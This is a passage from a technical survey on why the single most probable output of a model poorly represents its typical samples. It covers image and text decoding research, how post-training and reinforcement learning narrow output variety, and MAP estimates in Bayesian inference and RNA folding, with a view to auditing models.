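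The two explanations can also work together, as with low-entropy distractors in text. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 values. Suppose that images of house numbers are plainer and vary less, so that they carry 0.1 bits less per value, or 307 bits less per image. If a model mistakenly gave these images a total probability of only 10⁻⁹⁰, each one would still be more probable than an ordinary CIFAR-10 image, because that total would be divided among far fewer images.

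Zhang and colleagues' objection concerns the true distribution of photographs, but an auditor wants to know about the model's distribution, including its errors. The auditor does not need to know which explanation is right, because either way the model assigns a higher likelihood to images of house numbers than to the images it usually generates, yet does not generate house numbers.

### Cartoons and blurs from diffusion models

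Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024), in *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, searched directly for high-density images using diffusion models, which start from random noise and gradually remove it. Their sampler runs normally until a chosen amount of noise is left, then removes the rest without adding further randomness. If the data were Gaussian, this would produce almost exactly the most probable image given the noisy one. For real images the method is approximate, but it worked well. With a model trained on CIFAR-10, they compared its results with 512 ordinary completions of the same noisy images, and none of the ordinary completions had a higher likelihood.

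Karczewski and colleagues then tried larger images, including faces and churches. When the sampler switched early, with a lot of noise left, it produced blank images. Switching at moderate noise produced pictures like cartoon drawings, although the training data contained no cartoons, and switching at low noise produced blurry photographs.

Detail seems to lower an image's likelihood. When Karczewski and colleagues blurred photographs of faces, the likelihood always rose, and it rose more with stronger blur. Across 1,344 images, they found a 97% correlation between a model's likelihood estimates and compressed file size, which they used to measure the amount of information in an image. The correlation may overstate how well file size predicts likelihood among ordinary photographs, because the images included seven levels of blur, from none to very strong, and blur affects both quantities.

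A model that gives cartoon-like images the highest density may still be correct, even if the data contains no cartoons. If fine textures such as hair and skin vary unpredictably, a smooth version can lie at the centre of all the variations and have the highest density even in a perfect model, as silence does for the sounds "s" and "f". Karczewski and colleagues conclude that an image generator should avoid the regions of both highest and lowest density. The model's ordinary samples look like photographs, but someone who inspected only its highest-density faces would think that it generates cartoons.

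## How the probability of a text relates to its quality

Research on text, much like research on images, has led to the advice to avoid both extremes of probability. Readers tend to find very probable text repetitive and very improbable text incoherent. Experiments support both tendencies, but they give weaker support to the claim that the best texts have an information content near the model's entropy.

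### Repetition under beam search

Text degeneration usually means generated text that is bland, incoherent or stuck in a loop. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, measured it in GPT-2 Large, which has 762 million parameters. They gave the model up to 40 tokens from the start of a web page and generated 5,000 continuations of at most 200 tokens with each decoding method. A continuation counted as repetitive if it ended with the same phrase at least three times in a row.

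One of the methods was their own nucleus sampling, also called top-p sampling. At each step, it keeps the most probable tokens until their combined probability reaches a threshold p, and draws the next token only from those. In the table, p is 95%.

| Source of the text | Information content (bits per token) | Repetitive texts |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3.6 | 0.28% |
| Greedy decoding | 0.6 | 73.66% |
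| Beam search, 16 partial outputs | 0.6 | 28.94% |
| Ancestral sampling | 4.5 | 0.22% |
| Nucleus sampling | 3.7 | 0.36% |

A better search would not have helped, because human text is far less probable than what beam search already finds. Wider beams reduced repetition, but mostly by making the text shorter. When the search kept 64 or more partial outputs, GPT-2 stopped immediately after the prompt.

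Researchers still disagree about why loops are so probable. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that people avoid stating the obvious, and that a model trained to predict one word at a time has trouble learning this. *Repetition In Repetition Out* (Li, Lan and colleagues, 2023) attributes loops to repetition in the training data. It reports that they became much rarer when the model was made to ignore some of the repeated words during training. *DharmaOCR* (2026), a paper on small models that read text from images, still treats loops as a practical problem and concludes that they have no single cause.

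### The likelihood trap

Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020), in *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, measured how ratings change across the whole range of probabilities. They prompted a GPT-2 model of the same size with the first 20 words of a document. Every continuation had exactly 30 tokens. If lengths had varied, the most probable texts would mostly have been the shortest, and the raters might have been responding to length.

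A pool of 146 paid raters judged 100 continuations on a five-point scale from "Terrible" to "High Quality". Ratings rose with probability up to a natural log-probability of −58.09, or about 2.8 bits per token, and then fell. Zhang and colleagues call this fall the likelihood trap. For a prompt about the Atlanta Falcons, a continuation that repeated the prompt had a log-probability of −14, much higher than the −74 of a sensible continuation.

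Sampling rarely produces texts more probable than those at the quality peak. Less than 0.5% of the model's probability lay beyond the peak, although for some prompts the share was close to half. The location of the peak is uncertain because each point on the curve averages only five continuations.

In a larger comparison of decoding methods, Zhang and colleagues found that ancestral samples were the most varied but that raters liked them least. They also sampled from a version of the power distribution, which improves reasoning by favouring probable texts, but excluded texts more probable than the point where quality peaks. This method did worse than those that adjust probabilities one token at a time.

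The total probability of a text does not determine its quality. Zhang and colleagues paired samples drawn at a temperature of 0.7 with ancestral samples of the same total probability, and raters clearly preferred the low-temperature ones. Two texts can have the same total probability even if one is moderately predictable throughout and the other combines a few bizarre words with many obvious ones.

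### The expected information hypothesis

Meister and colleagues proposed an explanation for the peak, which they call the expected information hypothesis. Text seems human-like, they argue, when its information content is close to the average for natural language, because text with too much information is hard to process and text with too little is boring. If a model q approximates natural language well, the information content of a human-like text y should satisfy

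H(q) − ε ≤ −log q(y) ≤ H(q) + ε

for some small margin ε.

They tested this on stories from GPT-2 and news summaries from BART, a model that rewrites an input text, after training both models further for these tasks. Their eight decoding settings were greedy decoding, beam search with two widths, a more varied form of beam search, ancestral sampling, two samplers that cut off improbable tokens, and minimum Bayes risk decoding. For each setting and task, five annotators scored 200 texts from 0 to 7 on two criteria, such as fluency and naturalness.

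Meister and colleagues estimated the model's entropy for each input from 100 samples and set ε to one standard deviation of the information content. Stories whose information content was within ε of the entropy scored significantly higher on average than the others. The worst-rated stories mostly had information content that was too low, and the same trend appeared when the researchers divided information content by length.

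The experiment hardly tests whether too much information is bad, since fewer than 5% of the rated texts had too much. Most of the settings favour probable text, so the experiment mainly compares typical texts with overly probable ones. Repetition could therefore explain the low scores outside the range, regardless of the model's entropy. The rated texts also included the human originals, which usually lay near the entropy and ranked first or tied for first 63% of the time, so some of the difference may be due to people writing better stories than GPT-2.

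### Locally typical sampling

In *Locally Typical Sampling* (2022), Meister, Pimentel and colleagues turned the idea into a decoding method. They apply the criterion to each token separately, because a text whose overall probability is typical can still contain a nonsensical word if the rest is very predictable.

At each step, the method computes the entropy of the next-token distribution and ranks the tokens by how close their information content is to this entropy. Starting with the closest, it keeps tokens until their combined probability reaches a threshold τ. It then rescales their probabilities to add up to 1 and draws one token.

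Suppose a model continuing "The lost key was under the" gives seven words the probabilities below. The entropy of this distribution is 2.36 bits.

| Next word | Probability | Information content (bits) | Distance from the entropy (bits) | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mat | 0.40 | 1.32 | 1.03 | 4 |
| bed | 0.20 | 2.32 | 0.03 | 1 |
| sofa | 0.15 | 2.74 | 0.38 | 2 |
| table | 0.10 | 3.32 | 0.97 | 3 |
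| stairs | 0.08 | 3.64 | 1.29 | 5 |
| snow | 0.05 | 4.32 | 1.97 | 6 |
| piano | 0.02 | 5.64 | 3.29 | 7 |

With a threshold of 0.3, the method keeps "bed" and "sofa", whose combined probability is 0.35, and chooses "bed" 57% of the time. It never chooses "mat", the most probable word, whereas nucleus sampling with the same threshold would always choose it. With a threshold of 0.95, both methods keep every word except "piano". If a product used this method with a threshold of 0.3, an auditor who tested it with greedy decoding would see "mat", which users would never see.

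Despite its name, the method does not always produce typical sequences. For the coin that lands heads 90% of the time, heads carries 0.15 bits of information and tails carries 3.32, while the entropy is 0.47 bits per flip. Heads is closer to the entropy, so the method keeps only heads at any threshold up to 0.9. It then returns the all-heads sequence, which is the most probable one but lies outside the typical set for long series.

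Meister and colleagues compared locally typical sampling with other methods on stories and news summaries, again with five annotators and 200 texts per setting. The table gives average ratings out of 5, with standard errors of 0.02 for stories and 0.03 for summaries. For locally typical sampling, it shows the rating at the better of two thresholds.

| Source of the text | Stories | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
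| People | 4.12 | 4.31 |
| Ancestral sampling | 4.13 | 4.29 |
| Nucleus sampling, p = 0.95 | 4.13 | 4.26 |
| Locally typical sampling | 4.15 | 4.32 |
| Beam search | not tested | 4.35 |

These differences are too small to show that readers prefer locally typical text. The ratings may also have been too coarse to detect real differences, since ancestral sampling scored as well as human writing even though the paper's example of it contains the phrase "sadistic rec thunking of time stopping magic circle". Locally typical sampling had a clearer advantage in controlling repetition. Its stories stayed near the human level of repetition for most thresholds, while nucleus sampling was more sensitive to its setting.

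Sen, Sengupta and Dasgupta (2025), in *Advancing Decoding Strategies*, report that the method can still choose incoherent words when the context is ambiguous. They propose a variant that also accounts for how well a word's meaning fits the context.

### Why typical samples can read badly

Ancestral sampling already draws mostly from the model's typical set, although language models do not meet the conditions of Shannon's original theorem. Yet readers often dislike these samples, which is puzzling if they prefer typical text. Meister and colleagues answer that the model's typical set differs from that of human language, perhaps because the model estimates the probabilities of rare tokens badly. Holtzman and colleagues call these tokens the "unreliable tail" and argue that they make ancestral samples incoherent.

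Holtzman and colleagues' measurements fit this answer. The average information content of ancestral samples is an estimate of the model's entropy, which was about 4.5 bits per token for GPT-2. Human text averaged 3.6 bits per token under GPT-2, a difference of about 175 bits over 200 tokens. Human writing was therefore unusually probable compared with GPT-2's own samples, so a continuation that reads like human writing may be a poor example of what the model usually produces.

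A model can predict human text almost perfectly and still have the wrong entropy. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* cites a bound on this error that Braverman and colleagues proved in 2020. For a 100-token text with a vocabulary of 50,000, the bound allows a model's entropy to be wrong by about 7 bits per token even if its prediction loss is only 0.0014 bits per token above the minimum. This is a worst case, but it explains why good predictions of human text do not guarantee good samples.

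Earlier work found that entropy per token rises and quality falls as a generated text gets longer. Larger models do not seem to avoid this problem. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, 2025) studied models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters and found that errors build up at a similar rate in large and small models. Cutting off improbable tokens improves the text but makes it less varied.

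### Entropy-aligned decoding

*Entropy-Aligned Decoding* proposes a method called EPIC that corrects the entropy by looking ahead. For each candidate token y, it estimates F(y), the entropy of the next few tokens if the model chooses y. It then changes the token's probability q(y) to

q′(y) = q(y) e^(−αF(y)) / Z

where Z makes the new probabilities add up to 1. A positive α favours tokens that lead to predictable text, and a negative α favours tokens that lead to varied text. The method fits α to each task so that the average entropy ahead matches that of held-out text written by people or by a larger model.

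For example, suppose two tokens are equally probable, but the entropy of what follows is 4 nats for the first and 9 nats for the second. With α = 0.2, the largest value in the paper's experiments, the first token's probability rises from 50% to 73%. Computing F for every token in the vocabulary would be too slow, so EPIC first uses bounds on the entropy to rule out most tokens. About four tokens per step need the full calculation, by the paper's estimate.

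The paper also describes EPIC as making both repetition and gibberish less likely. A single value of α cannot do this directly, because the factor e^(−αF) either only falls or only rises as F increases. A positive α discourages gibberish but makes a token that leads into a repetitive loop more probable.

The main results compare EPIC with min-p sampling, which drops every token whose probability is below a fixed fraction of the most probable token's. The first two columns show how often ChatGPT-5, as the judge, preferred each method to min-p. The last column shows the percentage of school mathematics problems solved, using the better result where the paper reports two settings.

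| Method | Stories | Summaries | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC | 58% | 56% | 85.4% |
| Top-k sampling (only the k most probable tokens) | 54% | 49% | 72.0% |
| Nucleus sampling | 51% | 52% | 74.4% |
| Locally typical sampling | 43% | 49% | 74.4% |
| Min-p sampling | – | – | 75.6% |
| Greedy decoding | – | – | 79.3% |

EPIC came first in all three tests, but the evidence is limited. No human readers took part. The mathematics scores all fit a sample of 82 problems, which would mean that EPIC solved 70 and greedy decoding 65. The tests also did not include ancestral sampling at a temperature of 1, so they do not show how much better EPIC is than the samples whose poor quality it is meant to explain.

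The paper's coin example also contains a slip. For a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, it gives the probability of 20 heads in a row as 0.08, but the correct value is 0.0008, or 0.08%.

### Do the newer samplers help?

Min-p may be no better than older methods, which would make beating it less impressive. Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, reanalysed the human ratings from the 2024 paper that introduced min-p. That paper had left out the scores for sampling without any cut-off, a third of the total. Schaeffer and colleagues compared min-p with this plain sampling and with nucleus sampling, on quality and diversity, at three temperatures. After they corrected for the number of tests, min-p was significantly better in only one of the 12 comparisons, for quality against plain sampling at a temperature of 3, which is far above normal settings. In their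 written comments, more raters preferred plain sampling than min-p.

Schaeffer and colleagues also ran four samplers on school mathematics problems, using models of up to 9 billion parameters from the Qwen, Mistral, Llama and Gemma families. Min-p did no better overall than the others when the researchers tried the same number of settings for each sampler. Much of a new sampler's apparent advantage can therefore come from more careful tuning. The result may not hold for the much larger models of 2026.

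### Probability and reward after post-training

Post-training complicates the relationship, because it trains a model towards high-scoring text. Tan, Valvoda and colleagues (2024), in *A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models*, start from a standard description of the ideal result:

q₊(y) = p(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z

Here p is the model before this training, r(y) is the score that a reward model gives to text y, and β controls how strongly the score counts. Taking logarithms gives

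log q₊(y) = log p(y) + r(y)/β − log Z

If we draw many independent texts from q₊, the average of the left side approaches −H, where H is the entropy of q₊. The averages of log p(y) and r(y)/β therefore have a nearly constant sum, so a large collection with a higher average log-probability under the original model should have a lower average reward. This argument applies the typical set to collections of whole texts, which are independent even though the tokens within each text are not.

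Tan and colleagues tested this with a version of Llama 2 7B trained to be helpful, using five sampling methods at five temperatures each. Across individual texts, the rank correlation between original probability and reward was 0.38, so more probable texts tended to score higher. Across collections of texts, the correlation was −0.93, and higher temperatures gave higher average rewards. Someone who compared only individual texts would therefore have been wrong about which settings scored best.

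The second correlation is less secure than it looks, because Tan and colleagues computed it from 50,000 collections made by resampling the outputs of only 25 settings. All the scores also came from a reward model, so the result does not show that people prefer the less probable collections.

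## How much output variety remains after post-training

Post-training usually makes a model's outputs less varied, which should bring the mode closer to the typical output. In the coin examples, likewise, the most probable series comes up more often when the total entropy is lower. Much of the evidence that the mode is unrepresentative comes from translation systems and from language models with little or no post-training, so it may not hold for today's chat models.

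### The branching factor

The branching factor is the effective number of plausible next tokens. For outputs of N tokens with a total entropy of H, measured in nats (units based on natural logarithms), it is

B = e^(H/N)

A model that chooses between two equally likely tokens at every step has a branching factor of 2. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has a branching factor of 1.38. For outputs of N tokens, the effective number of complete outputs is the branching factor raised to the power N.

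In *LLM Probability Concentration*, Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) estimated the branching factor from 50 samples per prompt. For short samples, they averaged the entropy of the next-token distribution over the steps. For long ones, they divided the information content by the number of tokens, which takes less compute and gives nearly the same result according to the theorem of Mudireddy and colleagues. They then averaged over the samples and took the exponential.

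These estimates are somewhat low because 50 samples miss rare paths with many choices and nucleus sampling at 90% removed the least probable tokens. Models also divide text into tokens differently, so the raw numbers are comparable only within a model family.

### Base models and chat models

Yang and colleagues compared Llama 2 and Llama 3 base models, which have had no post-training, with their chat versions on tasks that included exam questions, news articles and stories. The base models' branching factors were usually two to five times those of the chat versions. The difference was greatest at the start of the output, where the branching factor could be 12 for a base model and 1.2 for its chat version.

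How much variety drops depends on the task and the training. In one series of models writing stories, training on example answers cut the branching factor from 4.05 to 2.35, and training on human preferences then cut it to 2.17. Some models start out too varied. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that fine-tuning can move a model's variety towards that of the target data, whether it starts too low or too high.

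The branching factor also tends to fall as an output gets longer. To find out whether post-training causes this, Yang and colleagues replaced the first 30 or 60 tokens of the output with random ones. In both base and chat models, the branching factor jumped and then generally fell again as the model continued. The decline therefore seems to come from models building on their own text, while post-training lowers the branching factor overall.

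Unexpected events can also raise the branching factor. In a scenario where a robot had to carry a package through a warehouse, it tended to be higher when a message reported an obstacle than when the message reported normal progress, though the effect was small for the most heavily post-trained models. An auditor who tests only routine situations could therefore underestimate how much a model's behaviour varies in unexpected ones.

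Chain of thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering, does not necessarily add variety at each step. Yang and colleagues compared Llama models trained to produce long reasoning with ordinary Llama chat models on exam questions. The reasoning models had a lower branching factor at every output length measured, so their longer outputs do not explain the difference.

If few tokens are plausible, the decoding settings should matter less. The table shows accuracy on science and mathematics questions with a cautious setting (temperature 0.6 and nucleus sampling at 90%) and with ancestral sampling.

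| Model | Cautious setting | Ancestral sampling | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B, chat | 78.5% | 75.9% | 3% |
| Llama-3-70B, base | 78.0% | 63.5% | 19% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, reasoning | 66.3% | 59.7% | 10% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, chat | 63.0% | 50.5% | 20% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 54.0% | 37.0% | 31% |

The settings affected both chat models less than their base versions. Yang and colleagues describe the variation in post-trained models as typically below 10%, but the small chat model lost 20%, about as much as the large base model. A low branching factor does not guarantee consistent answers. At the cautious setting, the 8B and 70B reasoning models both had a branching factor of 1.23, but the standard deviation of single-answer accuracy was 27.1 for the 8B model and 14.3 for the 70B model.

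### What a branching factor of 1.2 still allows

Even with a nearly deterministic branching factor of 1.2, the effective number of outputs grows exponentially with length. It is 1.2^5, or about 2.5, for five tokens, about 38 for 20 tokens, and about 4 × 10³⁹ for 500 tokens.

If all these outputs were equally likely, each would have a probability of about 2.5 × 10⁻⁴⁰, the lowest probability the mode can have at this entropy. *Entropy-informed Decoding* (2026) uses the general rule that the most probable outcome has a probability of at least e^(−H). This holds because entropy is an average of information contents, and an average cannot be lower than the smallest value in it.

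The mode can be much more probable than this minimum. If each of the 500 steps is an independent choice between two tokens, a branching factor of 1.2 means that the likelier token has a probability of about 95.54%. The mode has the likelier token at every step, so its probability is 0.9554^500, or about one in 8 billion. A typical sample has the less likely token at about 22 steps.

The branching factor alone does not determine how probable the mode is. A model could give one fixed 500-token reply, its mode, half the time and otherwise choose uniformly among 4 × 10⁷⁸ other texts of that length. Its branching factor would also be 1.2.

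Many different texts can also have the same meaning. The 22 less likely tokens might all be synonyms, or one of them might be "not". *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu that used TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. After post-training, for 40% to 79% of the questions, all the sampled answers to a question had the same meaning. The same paper cites Hamilton and Mimno, who traced one model's repeated use of a character called Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in its post-training data. The wording of such stories can vary widely while the name and setting stay the same.

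### Short answers

For short answers, one output often accounts for nearly all the samples. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, for a random whole number from 1 to 100. It answered 42 in 78% of 200 calls. They also had it answer opinion surveys in the role of people with a given age, income, party and other traits. They repeated each combination of person and question 50 times, and for 57% of the combinations the model gave the same answer every time.

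In the models that Jang and colleagues could compare, post-training made them worse at choosing at random with stated probabilities, such as 70% for one option and 30% for the other. The researchers measured how much probability would have to move between options for the answers to match the target. For the open model OLMo-2, the average rose from 24% in the base model to 32%, 41% and 44% after successive stages of post-training.

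GPT-4o could describe distributions that it failed to follow. Given a 70/30 target, it chose the first option in all 200 calls, but it gave the correct percentages when Jang and colleagues asked it to describe the distribution. This is weak evidence, because the prompt had stated the percentages. The survey results are better evidence, since asking the model directly how the public would answer roughly halved the error compared with adding up its role-played answers. An auditor therefore can't rely on a model's description of a distribution in place of sampling its outputs.

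### Why reinforcement learning narrows outputs

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a model on tasks where a program can check the answer. In the simplest case, a correct output gets a reward of 1 and an incorrect one gets 0, so the average reward is the probability of a correct output. Dymetman (2026) points out in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that this objective neither rewards nor penalizes variety. A model that always gives the same correct solution has an average reward of 1, the same as a model that spreads its outputs over a thousand correct solutions.

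Even when the objective doesn't reward entropy, a model that splits its outputs evenly between two correct solutions can earn the maximum reward. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, wrongly state that any optimal model must then put all its probability on a single output. Their proof establishes only that a single-output optimum exists. However, the average confidence of Qwen3-8B rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98 in their experiment, which fits the idea that training narrows outputs.

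The narrowing can come from the way training proceeds. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analysed an idealized model that adjusts a separate score for each outcome. If pᵢ is the probability of outcome i, and aᵢ is its reward minus the current average reward, then

d/dt log(p₁/p₂) = p₁a₁ − p₂a₂

If both outcomes are correct, a₁ and a₂ have the same value a, and the right side becomes a(p₁ − p₂). The more common outcome becomes more likely relative to the other, because the model produces it more often and training therefore reinforces it more.

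For example, suppose a model gives one correct solution 20% of the time, a second correct solution 10% of the time, and a wrong answer the other 70%. Solving the equations for these three outcomes gives the following results as training raises accuracy.

| Accuracy | 30% | 50% | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of correct outputs that use the first solution | 67% | 71% | 83% | 93% | 98% |

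A two-to-one lead grows to more than ten to one by the time the model is 99% accurate, even though the two solutions always earn the same reward. Sinha and colleagues conclude that collapse onto a few outcomes is inevitable under this objective. In this example, however, the collapse slows as accuracy rises, because *a* approaches zero when nearly every output is correct. Stopping training early can therefore preserve some variety.

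Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the model's original distribution. In theory, when the penalty is very weak, the single best result is the original distribution with the wrong outputs removed and the relative probabilities of the correct ones unchanged. Dymetman used a small example to show why training may not reach it. Each output consists of three tokens, chosen from 0, 1 and 2, and is correct if the first and last tokens match. The trained model's only input is the previous token, so the first token is no longer available when it generates the third. The safest strategy is then to repeat one token.

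With one strength of penalty, 97% of the outputs were 000, 111 or 222, and with half that penalty, 97% were 000. The ideal distribution would have given about 49% of the probability to the other six correct outputs. Large language models can use all the earlier tokens, but Dymetman argues that they cannot represent every such distribution either.

### Measurements on problems with several solutions

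d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, tested the effect on problems with several correct solutions, such as colouring a graph so that connected points have different colours. A program checks each answer and identifies which solution it uses, so rewording does not count as variety. ("Mode collapse" is the usual name for this loss of variety, though a "mode" here means any distinct solution.) Their measure is the probability that two correct answers to the same problem use different solutions:

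D = 1 − Σ q²

where the sum runs over the solutions and q is each one's share of the correct answers. Two equally common solutions give D = 0.5, and a single solution gives zero.

Researchers trained the small model Qwen2.5-3B with three reinforcement learning methods on five kinds of problem. Variety fell in 14 of the 15 comparisons. Before training, the model solved 73 of 128 Python problems in more than one way, but afterwards it did so for as few as 22.

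Much stronger models also repeat themselves. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026, answered 128 graph problems eight times each and got all 1,024 answers right, but the eight answers to each problem contained an average of only 1.16 different colourings. Some of the Python problems had several hundred known solutions, but 512 attempts produced only one to four of them. d'Aliberti and colleagues did not test the hosted models before reinforcement learning, so these results do not show how much of the repetition came from that training.

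Models can gain accuracy without this loss of variety. d'Aliberti and colleagues saved one example of each correct solution that a model found and kept training the model on all of them equally. Averaged over the five kinds of problem, this raised both accuracy and variety in the three small models they trained. Different models also tend to produce different solutions, so one model's output is a poor predictor of another's.

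### Annotators' preference for familiar text

Human ratings can narrow a model's outputs even if the training method does not. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested whether annotators prefer familiar text. From a dataset of human ratings, they took 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with the same correctness rating. For each of two base models, the responses to which the model assigned higher probability tended to get higher helpfulness ratings.

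To work out the consequences, Zhang and colleagues assumed that the reward for a response is its true quality plus α times its log-probability under the base model. If β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the base model, the ideal result of training raises the base model's probabilities to the power

γ = 1 + α/β

before taking quality into account. Among equally good responses, this is the power distribution, with γ as the exponent. Suppose a base model tells four equally good jokes with probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. With an exponent of 4, it would tell the first joke 72% of the time and the last one 0.3% of the time.

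The experiment is better evidence for the direction of this effect than for its size. Zhang and colleagues estimated α as 0.57 and 0.65 with the two base models, but they used log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response. The estimates therefore do not give the exponent for real training.

Zhang and colleagues call the preference "typicality bias", but by "typical" they mean probable under the base model, not belonging to its typical set. This preference pushes a model towards the base model's mode and can push it out of the typical set.

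One remedy is to ask the model for several responses with a probability for each, such as five jokes about coffee instead of one. In creative writing, this made outputs 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as those from direct requests. So a model that gives the same joke every time may still be able to produce many others. An auditor who tests only one phrasing of a request learns little about the variety another would produce.

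### What one greedy output represents

After post-training, one greedy output is often a good guide to how a model's replies begin, which option it picks in a short answer, and which solution it uses for a familiar kind of problem. It is less reliable for the final answer after long reasoning. On the karate problem, for example, most of Qwen2-7B's samples disagreed with its greedy answer. It is a poor guide to the exact wording of a long text, even when most samples agree in meaning.

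An auditor also can't learn from a greedy output how often a model does something else. Yang and colleagues give the example of a step where one token has a probability of 99% and the other 1%, but the rarer token leads to a completely different continuation. The branching factor at that step is only 1.06. Greedy decoding would never take the rarer path, but sampling would take it about 10,000 times in a million such requests.

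## The single most probable explanation in Bayesian inference

The mode is also a standard answer in Bayesian inference, where the distribution is over possible explanations of some evidence instead of a model's outputs. Each explanation is a joint assignment, which gives a value to every hidden cause. For example, if an alarm goes off on a machine with three parts, any of which may have failed, one of the eight possible explanations is that the pump failed but the valve and the fuse are fine.

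Inference starts from a prior p(x), the probability of explanation x before anyone sees the evidence, and a likelihood p(e | x), the probability of the evidence e if x is true. Bayes' rule combines them into the posterior:

p(x | e) = p(e | x) p(x) / Σ p(e | x′) p(x′)

The maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate is the explanation with the highest posterior probability, or the highest posterior density if the causes are continuous. A large part of the method's appeal is that one can find this estimate without computing the denominator in Bayes' rule, because the denominator is the same for every explanation.

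### An explanation that is probably wrong about every part

Suppose the posterior assigns probability 0.28 to the failure of all three parts (written 111), 0.24 to a false alarm (000), and 0.16 to each of the three explanations in which exactly one part failed. This could happen if power surges tend to break all the parts together. The mode is 111, yet the probability that any given part has failed is only 0.28 + 0.16 = 0.44.

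| Explanation | Probability | Expected number of parts it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 111 | 0.28 | 3 × 0.56 = 1.68 |
| 000 | 0.24 | 3 × 0.44 = 1.32 |
| 100, 010 or 001 | 0.16 each | 0.56 + 2 × 0.44 = 1.44 |

Two explanations drawn at random from this posterior differ in 1.48 parts on average. The mode is therefore further from the draws than they are from one another, whereas in the biased coin example it was closer.

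The centroid is the explanation with the fewest expected errors, which here is 000. It can also mislead, since an engineer who acted on it would treat the alarm as false even though the probability that at least one part has failed is 0.76. If the engineer knew that exactly one part had failed, and each was equally likely to be the one, the centroid would still be 000, even though that explanation would be impossible.

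A single explanation can also give bad predictions. In an example from University of Auckland lecture notes, three hypotheses have posterior probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The most probable (MAP) hypothesis classifies a new case as positive, and the other two classify it as negative. Weighting all three by their probabilities gives a 0.6 probability that the case is negative, but someone using only the MAP hypothesis would predict positive.

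A complete explanation also has to assign a state to causes whose probability the evidence hardly changes. Some researchers therefore look for relevant explanations in Bayesian networks, which are models of how causes and effects depend on one another. In 2011, Yuan, Lim and Lu proposed choosing the partial assignment that makes the evidence most probable relative to its probability if the assignment were false. Suppose the alarm raises the probability of a worn belt from 50% to 55% and that of a cracked shaft from 1% to 20%. The belt is the more probable cause, but the shaft is more relevant because its odds have risen 25-fold, compared with only 1.2-fold for the belt.

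### The most probable fold of an RNA molecule

RNA folding is a real example of the three-part problem, with far more parts. An RNA molecule is a chain of bases, some of which pair up and fold the chain. A secondary structure is a list of these pairs, and a molecule of n bases has about 1.8ⁿ possible structures, according to *SeqFold*. A physical model gives each structure a free energy, and structures with lower free energy are more probable. Biologists long used the structure with the minimum free energy as their prediction. This is the most probable structure, as *Computing the Partition Function for Kinetically Trapped RNA Secondary Structures* notes.

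Ding, Chan and Lawrence (2006), in *Clustering of RNA Secondary Structures with Application to Messenger RNAs*, checked how well the most probable structure represents the rest in 100 randomly chosen human messenger RNAs. Its probability was about one in 93,000 for the shortest molecule (425 bases) and 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁴¹ for the longest (8,458 bases). For each molecule, they drew 1,000 structures from the model's distribution, grouped similar structures into clusters and computed centroids.

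The distance between two structures is the number of pairs that appear in only one of them. *RNAalifold* gives a structure's average distance from the whole distribution as the sum of 1 − p for every pair it contains and p for every pair it lacks, where p is the pair's probability. Including a pair therefore reduces the average distance exactly when p is above 1/2, so the centroid consists of the pairs that appear in more than half of the samples. Minimum Bayes risk decoding applies the same idea to text.

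The table shows average distances from the samples, per 100 bases. The last column averages each sample's distance from the nearest cluster's centroid.

| Position of the most probable structure | Molecules | Most probable structure | Overall centroid | Cluster centroids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the largest cluster, which holds over 70% of samples | 29 | 25.1 | 17.6 | 16.0 |
| In the largest cluster, which holds 70% or less | 16 | 24.9 | 17.8 | 14.7 |
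| Outside the largest cluster, which holds over 70% | 28 | 33.8 | 16.3 | 15.1 |
| Outside the largest cluster, which holds 70% or less | 27 | 31.8 | 18.8 | 15.5 |

On average, the overall centroid was 36.9% closer to the samples than the most probable structure was. The centroid minimizes this distance by definition, so only the size of the gap is informative.

Comparing the most probable structure with a random sample is more informative. Two samples differ on a pair with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most twice the probability that the centroid is wrong about it, so the average distance between samples is at most twice their average distance from the centroid. For the 28 molecules in the third row, this limit is 32.6, but the most probable structure's average distance from the samples is 33.8, so it represented those molecules less well than a randomly sampled structure would have.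 The other rows don't show which of the two is more representative.

Sampled structures of the messenger RNA for the muscle protein dystrophin formed three clusters containing 75%, 16% and 9% of the samples, and the most probable structure belonged to the 16% cluster. Changing the main local folds of the largest cluster into those of the second largest would mean breaking and re-forming 113 base pairs. For another molecule, the most probable structure resembled none of the 1,000 samples.

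A single centroid can also be unrepresentative. One molecule's samples split 55% to 45% between two clusters, and neither the most probable structure nor the overall centroid represented them well. Ding and colleagues recommend one centroid per cluster in such cases, and five or fewer clusters were enough for 92 of the 100 molecules. When they drew two new sets of 1,000 samples for the dystrophin molecule, the sets had no structure in common but contained the same three clusters. This is encouraging for an auditor because samples can reveal the main kinds of output and their shares even if no output recurs.

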